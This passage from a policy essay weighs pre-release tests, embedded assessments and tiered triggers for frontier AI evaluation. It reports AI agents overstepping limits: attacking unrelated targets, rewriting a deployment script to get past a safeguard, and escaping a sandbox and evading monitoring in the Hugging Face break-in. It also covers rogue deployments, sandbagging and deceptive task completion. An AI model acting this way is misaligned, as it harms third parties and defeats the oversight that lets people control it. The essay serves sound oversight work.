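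The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near or beyond one might also benefit from robustness tests. That seems sensible, but developers will usually use their own tests to measure that distance. If those tests understate how close a model is to a threshold, the developer will also ask for too little outside checking. The Forum represents the developers, and in its account they choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

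### Two results from the British institute

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, show what a government can learn about dangerous capabilities. AISI gave the model hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

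These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI therefore used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so AISI couldn't conclude much about its skill with industrial equipment.

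The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. This conclusion is narrower than a reader might infer from the headline number, and more useful for deciding who should have access to the model.

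A launch without catastrophe is weak evidence that a model's cyber abilities are harmless. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' argument that people made too much of Mythos, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. The comparison is fair, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated attacks. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and AISI had tested what Mythos Preview could do when someone explicitly directed it to attack.

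AISI wanted to know what Astra would do without such directions. In OpenAI's own test of this, built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked a tempting target planted outside its assigned task. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other situations, and AISI's results supported that warning. AISI simulated a difficult cyber exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated suppliers of open-source software that were unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs.

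In a September 28 post, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, although on OpenAI's own tests Astra had stayed within its limits better than Sol. This discrepancy is the best argument in the Astra card for letting outsiders choose their own methods, since repeating OpenAI's test would presumably have produced another zero.

It is unclear how Astra would behave outside a simulation. The model often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the result is much less alarming. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. AISI also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted.

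### When a test stops a release

OpenAI released Astra with AISI's findings in the card. It had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but shelved it at the end of September because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

If that account is right, a test before release did what supporters say it can do. A large company gave up a planned launch of its newest model because of the model's behavior, at a time when rivals were releasing theirs. Users might have noticed that behavior only after it had caused damage.

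It's less clear what can be learned from the case about outside testing. OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, and the news came out through the press. The Hugging Face break-in had also made this failing very damaging for the company, so it may have been unusually willing to hold a model back. Astra had gone beyond its authorised limits in AISI's simulations, yet OpenAI released it. The later model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter. An outsider would need both models' results on the same test to know which. So the case is good evidence that testing can stop a release when the developer wants it to, but it doesn't show that a bad result from an outside tester would be enough.

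### Updates after the test

A test before release covers only the version tested. About a month after AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, it tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. "Cooling Tower" had been the clearest limit on what the model could do in April, but the model had passed that limit by mid-May.

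A model's measured ability can also rise without any update. In April, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attacker who used more tokens could therefore get better results from the same version AISI tested.

Supporters can reply that AISI did catch the change, because it tested again. The institute examines models both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This is a good reply, but it means that the position requires much more testing. "Before each release" has to include before each significant update, and few organisations can do this work.

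### Weak access, and sometimes none

Outside testers often lack what they need. When AISI tested Astra, it had planned to rely on summaries of the model's reasoning in its cyber tests, but OpenAI's interface did not provide them consistently, and up to 80% were missing in long cyber simulations. AISI also found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, following instructions about this in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability could help a model evade monitoring. But AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it couldn't say whether Astra would evade monitors in practice.

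Apollo had a similar problem. It could read Astra's chain of thought for two days but had never had the same access to Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models recognised a test. These limits mean that "tested by AISI and Apollo" covers much less than a reader might assume, though the findings are still useful.

AISI can also lose access to models, because it tests them under voluntary agreements, as CAISI does in the United States. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its testing before a release.

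On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but got no reply before publishing.

AISI regained access in October. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House changed course after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

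Accounts differ on how much access AISI had lost. LBC describes a White House ban and blames it for AISI not testing Mythos 5.1. But The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, and Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. At least one frontier model was released without the British test. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

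### The model is already at work

The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that release may be the wrong deadline. By the time outsiders test a model, the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks and giving it access to the company's code and internal systems. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to use it. Similar behavior in real internal use could cause damage before any customer has the model.

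Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before OpenAI's staff could use it, which partly answers the objection. But OpenAI runs those evaluations itself, and the model has to run before anyone can test it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off, and it disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

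## The case for deep investigations that are not tied to a release

By January 2025, METR was arguing that developers and outside testers had organised too much of their safety work around the release date. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR compared pre-release AI tests with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company that built it.

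A thief could copy the model's weights, its numerical parameters, and run it without the developer's safeguards. An employee could secretly use it for private or political ends. While working as an agent, the model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR's examples are sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights off the company's computers, and persuading or coercing people to help it. Such behavior could begin during training, before there is a finished model to test.

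METR also considers training harder to undo than release or internal use. A developer can stop misuse through a public API by closing it, or misuse by staff by taking away their access to the model. But the weights still exist, and someone can steal them. METR points out that laboratories working on dangerous pathogens need strict security long before they have anything to deploy, and wants the same for the most capable AI.

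METR still called testing before release likely necessary. Developers could easily address part of its complaint by testing earlier. METR itself asked them to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and OpenAI took a step in that direction by evaluating Astra's alignment before staff could use the model.

But an earlier test still evaluates only the model. Whether an agent inside a company can do damage also depends on the permissions staff give it, how much of its activity the monitors cover, and whether anyone reads the alerts. These can all change while the model stays the same. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) therefore set out a plan to assess "each company as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on industry-wide risk.

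### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, is the clearest case for this approach. According to Charnock and colleagues, the agents exploited a vulnerability in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and evaded OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reported that they broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

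No test on release day could have covered this harm, because it happened before then and the customer product had safeguards that the agents in the evaluation lacked. More testing of the same kind in the same sandbox would have given the agents more chances to escape.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that, during its cyber evaluations, internal models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Charnock and colleagues also cite a news report from August that one of Meta's models had compromised another company's systems in a similar way. In each case, the way the company had set up its tests was partly at fault.

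METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. Working on site helped because they could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

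On July 28, METR called for companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, a full inquiry should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It should also establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular parts of their training led to the behaviour. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. The team at OpenAI could not run the model, so it could not test how the agents behaved under different conditions.

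### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR had studied OpenAI's internal agents a few months before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

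The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own evaluations, tests of public models, system cards and findings from the three weeks its researcher had spent inside Anthropic.

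METR next wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the confidential information of its own that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out on May 19. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. However, any of them could have dropped out silently earlier.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

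To assess means, or what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure or working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish some of the tasks that would take a person weeks. They did well where progress is easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which an agent would need to stay hidden.

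To assess motive, meaning whether agents might attempt something harmful, METR relied mostly on what agents had already done. It documented 44 incidents, drawn from public reports, private disclosures by companies, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and how much it had done to hide this. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which seems right given how often models recognise a test.

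Opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied and METR's researcher at Anthropic found weaknesses. METR was more reassured that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language on hard problems, which gave a monitor that reads the reasoning a good chance of spotting a plan. METR checked whether models needed written reasoning partly by testing how well they did on four benchmarks without it.

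METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" expresses METR's judgement of mixed evidence, and nobody observed an agent start a rogue deployment in the study. Still, no system card contains a conclusion about four companies' internal agents. The reassuring part of that conclusion depends on models being poor at stealth and needing to reason in readable language, and either could change. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, and AISI had found Astra much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

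The study also covered only one of the dangers that METR had described in January 2025. It did not try to find out whether someone could steal the weights or whether an employee could secretly misuse a model, so a company could do well in the study and still be vulnerable to theft.

### The second exercise

METR had tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026. The dates fit an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, published on November 5 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If that is the second exercise, it differed from the first by covering one company instead of four and by studying how much AI was speeding up that company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving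 about twice as fast as before.

METR investigated Anthropic in more depth than it had the four companies. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR often and collected data for it. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

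METR now divides its proposed work with developers into three parts. For alignment, it would examine a company's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. For control, it would examine whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. The third part is the speed-up of research, which it studied at Anthropic. This division probably makes each assessment better, but without another round across several companies, like the one in the first report, readers can't tell whether the four companies covered in early 2026 have become safer or more dangerous since.

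A periodic review of a company doesn't have to go deep, either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't check whether the company's systems work as described.

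### How to put evaluators inside a company

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, want evaluators to be able to check this for themselves. In their September 2026 paper, they recommend that developers start hosting embedded assessments now, with evaluators working on site as inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. If a developer instead recreated parts of its systems for a remote evaluator, the evaluator would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the copy would need constant updating. On site, evaluators can talk to the people who run a safeguard and compare what they hear with what they see. The company can also keep its secrets on its own machines, whereas remote access would mean sending credentials over the internet.

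The paper breaks the design of such an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work; the developer gives its reasons for any refusal |
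| How long does it last? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods as a stopgap |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after particular events; unannounced, when the evaluator chooses | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights; rules for handling information; evaluator independence; legal protections | The parties settle all of these in advance |
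| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No formal route; a senior safety employee; an independent body such as the board; a government body | A named senior employee answers for the response; serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government if that fails |

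The recommendations on duration and publication are the most demanding. Charnock and colleagues want continuous access because capabilities change fast and evaluators who stay can check whether a repair still works later. These evaluators could also start investigating an incident sooner, since they would already know the systems and have legal agreements in place. Each quarter, they would report their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The developer would then publish a plan for responding.

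Current practice falls well short of this. Charnock and colleagues counted two embedded assessments, and METR and Redwood disclosed another in October. Each of the two organisations sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to test its monitoring of internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this, as they could have with continuous access.

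### What each level of audit could establish

Even an evaluator who works inside a company may depend on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor's conclusion depends on the company's honesty.

An audit at AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's own information. It could establish, for example, that a model refuses certain requests under the conditions the company described. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and can draw some conclusions about the risks from the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to begin at AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

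At AAL-3, auditors would take fewer assumptions for granted than at lower levels and look across all the relevant systems, processes and risks, but a company determined to mislead them might still succeed. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out a deception large enough to change their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research that would make these top two levels feasible.

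METR's first Frontier Risk Report looks like a step from AAL-1 towards AAL-2, because METR used confidential information to judge company-level risks. Its weakest point is that METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had trained a model to produce tidy explanations, those explanations would be poorer evidence of how the model had reached its answer. METR had no sure way to catch a company that lied about this, which shows why higher levels would matter. The report also covered only unintended behaviour by AI, while a full audit under the proposal would include misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction.

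### Companies that stay outside

Few companies have taken part in such investigations. METR reports in *Featured Research* that it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The list doesn't include any Chinese developers or xAI, though xAI has given METR access to its models for other work. METR was able to test DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without their makers' help because the models were already public, but it can't examine a company's permissions or internal monitoring that way. Deep investigations therefore depend more on the developer's cooperation than tests of released models do.

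Supporters can reply that the danger is concentrated at the companies with the most capable internal models, and that the first report covered four of the biggest developers. This is a fair defence of where to start, but it gets weaker as other companies catch up. Charnock and colleagues also concede that few organisations are qualified to do the work, even at the companies that agree to it.

### Changes between rounds

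A periodic report can also be out of date when it appears. METR's first assessment window closed in mid-March, the report came out in May, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. METR had documented sandbox escapes and warned that the risk was growing, so it had correctly identified the general danger. But readers could not have learned from the May report how OpenAI would configure a particular evaluation two months later.

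The later assessments also reached the public months after the period they covered. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and the public read about it on October 22. OpenAI had been expanding the system during the assessment. At Anthropic, three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR assessed the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The delay of almost four months limited the warning's use to anyone who wanted to act on it.

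Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. Deep periodic reviews would focus on things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated checks would track daily changes. One assumption behind the reassuring part of METR's conclusion would be that models still need readable reasoning for hard tasks, and METR could withdraw that conclusion once a model no longer did.

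This answers the objection well, as does continuous access, but both require a much larger effort than anyone has yet made. The embedded tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI used one or two outside researchers for three weeks each.

### Voluntary participation

These investigations happen only if companies agree to them. A company that lets evaluators in may have its failures published, while a competitor that refuses avoids this. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could therefore penalise well-intentioned companies, and that some companies might respond by refusing to take part or by granting less access.

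They reply that a company can also gain from credible scrutiny, and that incidents are expensive. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that found the gap first would have been cheaper. This argument should persuade a company that expects problems and wants to find them. It's less persuasive to one that believes its systems are fine, or that worries more about competitors than about accidents.

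The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic's promise is for an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support. So far, only the two companies that had already hosted embedded evaluators have promised embedded access.

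## The case for light checks on every model and deep ones when triggered

Even if every developer agreed to continuous embedded assessment, few organisations could do the work rigorously, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Because of this shortage, people who favour a tiered approach would run a light check, a cheap and mostly automated test, on every model and save expert time for those that meet a stated trigger.

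Developers also release models too often for experts to study each one closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company add new abilities with less training, so it can release better models more often. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives this as the reason for building automated tests that can keep up, while experts keep doing "deep dives".

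The time saved depends on how many models trigger a deep assessment. Suppose a developer releases 20 models a year, a light check takes 3 days of staff time, and a deep assessment takes 60. Deep assessments of every model would take 1,200 days. If the developer checks all 20 lightly and only 5 trigger a deep assessment, the total falls to 360 days. If 15 do, the total is 960 days, only a fifth less than assessing every model deeply.

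The argument is strongest when most releases change little. That is plausible for cheaper versions of an existing model, but less so for flagship models. If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as before, a trigger based on capability would also go off more often. The developer would then have to find more experts or, more cheaply, raise the trigger's threshold.

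### From comparison to simulation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of test that developers can run in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. This first test, a relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. The developer can stop there if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe to release without safeguards. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as an earlier one that needed safeguards and will have the same safeguards.

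If the comparison doesn't settle the question, the developer can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that most people lack and would need to cause severe harm, such as the laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model can supply that skill to a beginner. If it can't, the bottleneck remains and the developer has a reason to treat the risk as low.

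If the model removes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation. The simulation can be an uplift trial in which beginners carry out a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack. It gives a more direct estimate of how much the model would help an attacker.

The later tests cost more but rest on fewer assumptions. A relative assessment assumes that general scientific ability rises and falls with dangerous ability. A bottleneck assessment assumes that experts have picked the right bottleneck. A simulation can avoid both assumptions, but it has to be realistic. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers sometimes run these tests in parallel or out of order. For example, they might run a human trial early to check whether a supposed bottleneck stops beginners.

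The order can also fail when a model gains a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer may need a separate assessment even if its benchmark scores are lower than its predecessor's. People who accept the tiered approach can still disagree about which changes require more testing. The Forum suggests that some changes, such as a longer context window, might not need extra tests, but AISI lists a longer context window among its reasons to test again.

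### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

The light check consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the real danger. Before running them, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which has three main options. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, decide that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive can include expert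 red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

A high score doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive. This is partly sensible, because a costly study is worth doing only if it could change the decision. If the group already intends to apply the High safeguards, it may gain little from proving that the model needs them. But the group also decides whether a score just below the indicative threshold deserves a closer look. If it does want deeper testing, OpenAI promises to involve outsiders only "when available and feasible".

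The light check also doesn't cover every model. OpenAI's rules apply to every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. They also apply to major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. But they apply to small updates and distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. So someone at OpenAI has to notice the increase before the rules require the tests that would measure it.

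GPT-6 Astra shows how light and deep checks can work together. Its perfect score on ExploitBench was not enough to determine how dangerous it was, and OpenAI ran further evaluations before declaring the model Critical in September 2026.

The framework was out of date by then. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* also linked the rewrite to Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it classified Astra under the old text.

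No published rewrite had been found by early December 2026, although OpenAI had issued related documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, lists one of these, a separate Frontier Governance Framework that appeared thirteen months after the April 2025 text. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages.

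In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said it was working on a framework to put this into rules. That would depart from the tiered approach, since the most capable models would need the more demanding work every time, whatever they scored on a light check.

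### Anthropic's move from triggers to a calendar

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy also had two levels. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A new comprehensive assessment was required after either a large enough improvement on automated tests in risky fields or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic defined a large enough improvement on the tests as a fourfold or greater increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The officer responsible for the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

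Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this arrangement with a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model. A Risk Report covers the whole company, so Anthropic has to write one even if no model has made a large jump. Under the old rule, a worrying change in how staff used a model would have triggered a comprehensive assessment only if the responsible officer stepped in.

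Under the new schedule, if a model makes a large jump just after a Risk Report, the next full report could be almost six months away. Anthropic can reduce this problem by updating its risk assessment in the system card when it releases the model, but that helps less if it uses the model internally for months before release. The policy does bring some internal models into the scope of a Risk Report, based on how they compare with other models. Anthropic changed which models it uses for that comparison in version 3.1, according to Zhu.

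### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", meaning levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. It also uses alert thresholds, test results meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A model that sets off an alert may still be below the critical level, so the company has time to test it more thoroughly and prepare safeguards.

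An early warning is only useful if the company can tell what the warning is about. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said a model reached one critical level for AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, it removed the example of doubling, replaced those years with "historical rates", and dropped "can", so the definition now covers only a model that "has been used" in this way. On a literal reading, a model capable of speeding up research dramatically could remain below the level until someone used it to do so.

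### What each trigger can miss

The companies have used four kinds of trigger, sometimes in combination.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A test score | Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | Abilities outside the test; abilities that the testers failed to draw out or the model concealed; progress after models reach the top score |
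| A rise in training compute | Anthropic's former trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute | Gains from longer reasoning, better prompts and new tools; small models that learn from large ones |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic's Risk Report every three to six months | A large jump between two dates |
| An incident | OpenAI's promise to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing | Dangers that have not yet caused visible trouble; incidents that nobody notices |

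A test score is the most direct of these, because testers can choose questions that bear on the danger itself. But a low score can't rule out the danger. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. It also worries about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse in a test than in ordinary use. If OpenAI found that a model could do this, it would look for a workaround or assume a cautiously high score.

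A model's behavior in tests can't conceal how much computing power the developer used to train it. The developer also knows the figure early, so it can plan a deep assessment before training ends. But computing power has become a worse guide to ability, for the same reason OpenAI gives for releasing models more often. Anthropic saw this problem in 2024 and added the six-month condition because it had no measure of how much fine-tuning and better elicitation would improve a model.

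Testing on a fixed schedule avoids the need to measure anything to decide when a test is due, but progress doesn't follow a fixed schedule. Mythos Preview got past its clearest limit in AISI's tests within about a month, a change that testing every three months could have missed.

An incident can reveal a fault in how a company runs its models that the other triggers are likely to miss. The Hugging Face break-in revealed such a fault at OpenAI, but only after the harm was done. An incident also can't trigger a deep check unless someone notices it, so a company with poor monitoring would trigger these checks less often than a careful one.

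It is probably best to let any one of these triggers start a deep assessment. A dangerous model would then go without one only if it set off none of the triggers. The drawback is more false alarms, which use up the expert time that the tiered approach is supposed to save. Naver, a South Korean technology company, had a rule of this kind in 2024, when it aimed to evaluate its models every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

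### A trigger shared by all developers

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

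Perplexity has practical advantages as a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure it on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks work well. It also changes gradually, so a developer could see a threshold approaching.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Training compute misses those gains too. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but it calculated the figures from internal code, which outsiders can't check. A shared trigger would make it harder for one company to lower its standards quietly, but only if outsiders could verify the number.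 InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Other ways to combine light and deep work

A developer can also save effort by reporting only what has changed since its last full assessment. Readers who know the earlier model can then find the new information faster. OpenAI's *Safety* lists the company's October 2026 report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Google DeepMind partly did the same with its Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

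Small changes can add up to a large one. If each of ten updates made a model 5% better at some dangerous task, the developer could accurately report each change as minor. But after the tenth, the model would be 63% better than the version that received the full assessment. Developers can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully assessed model, as under Anthropic's 2024 policy, not just with the previous update.

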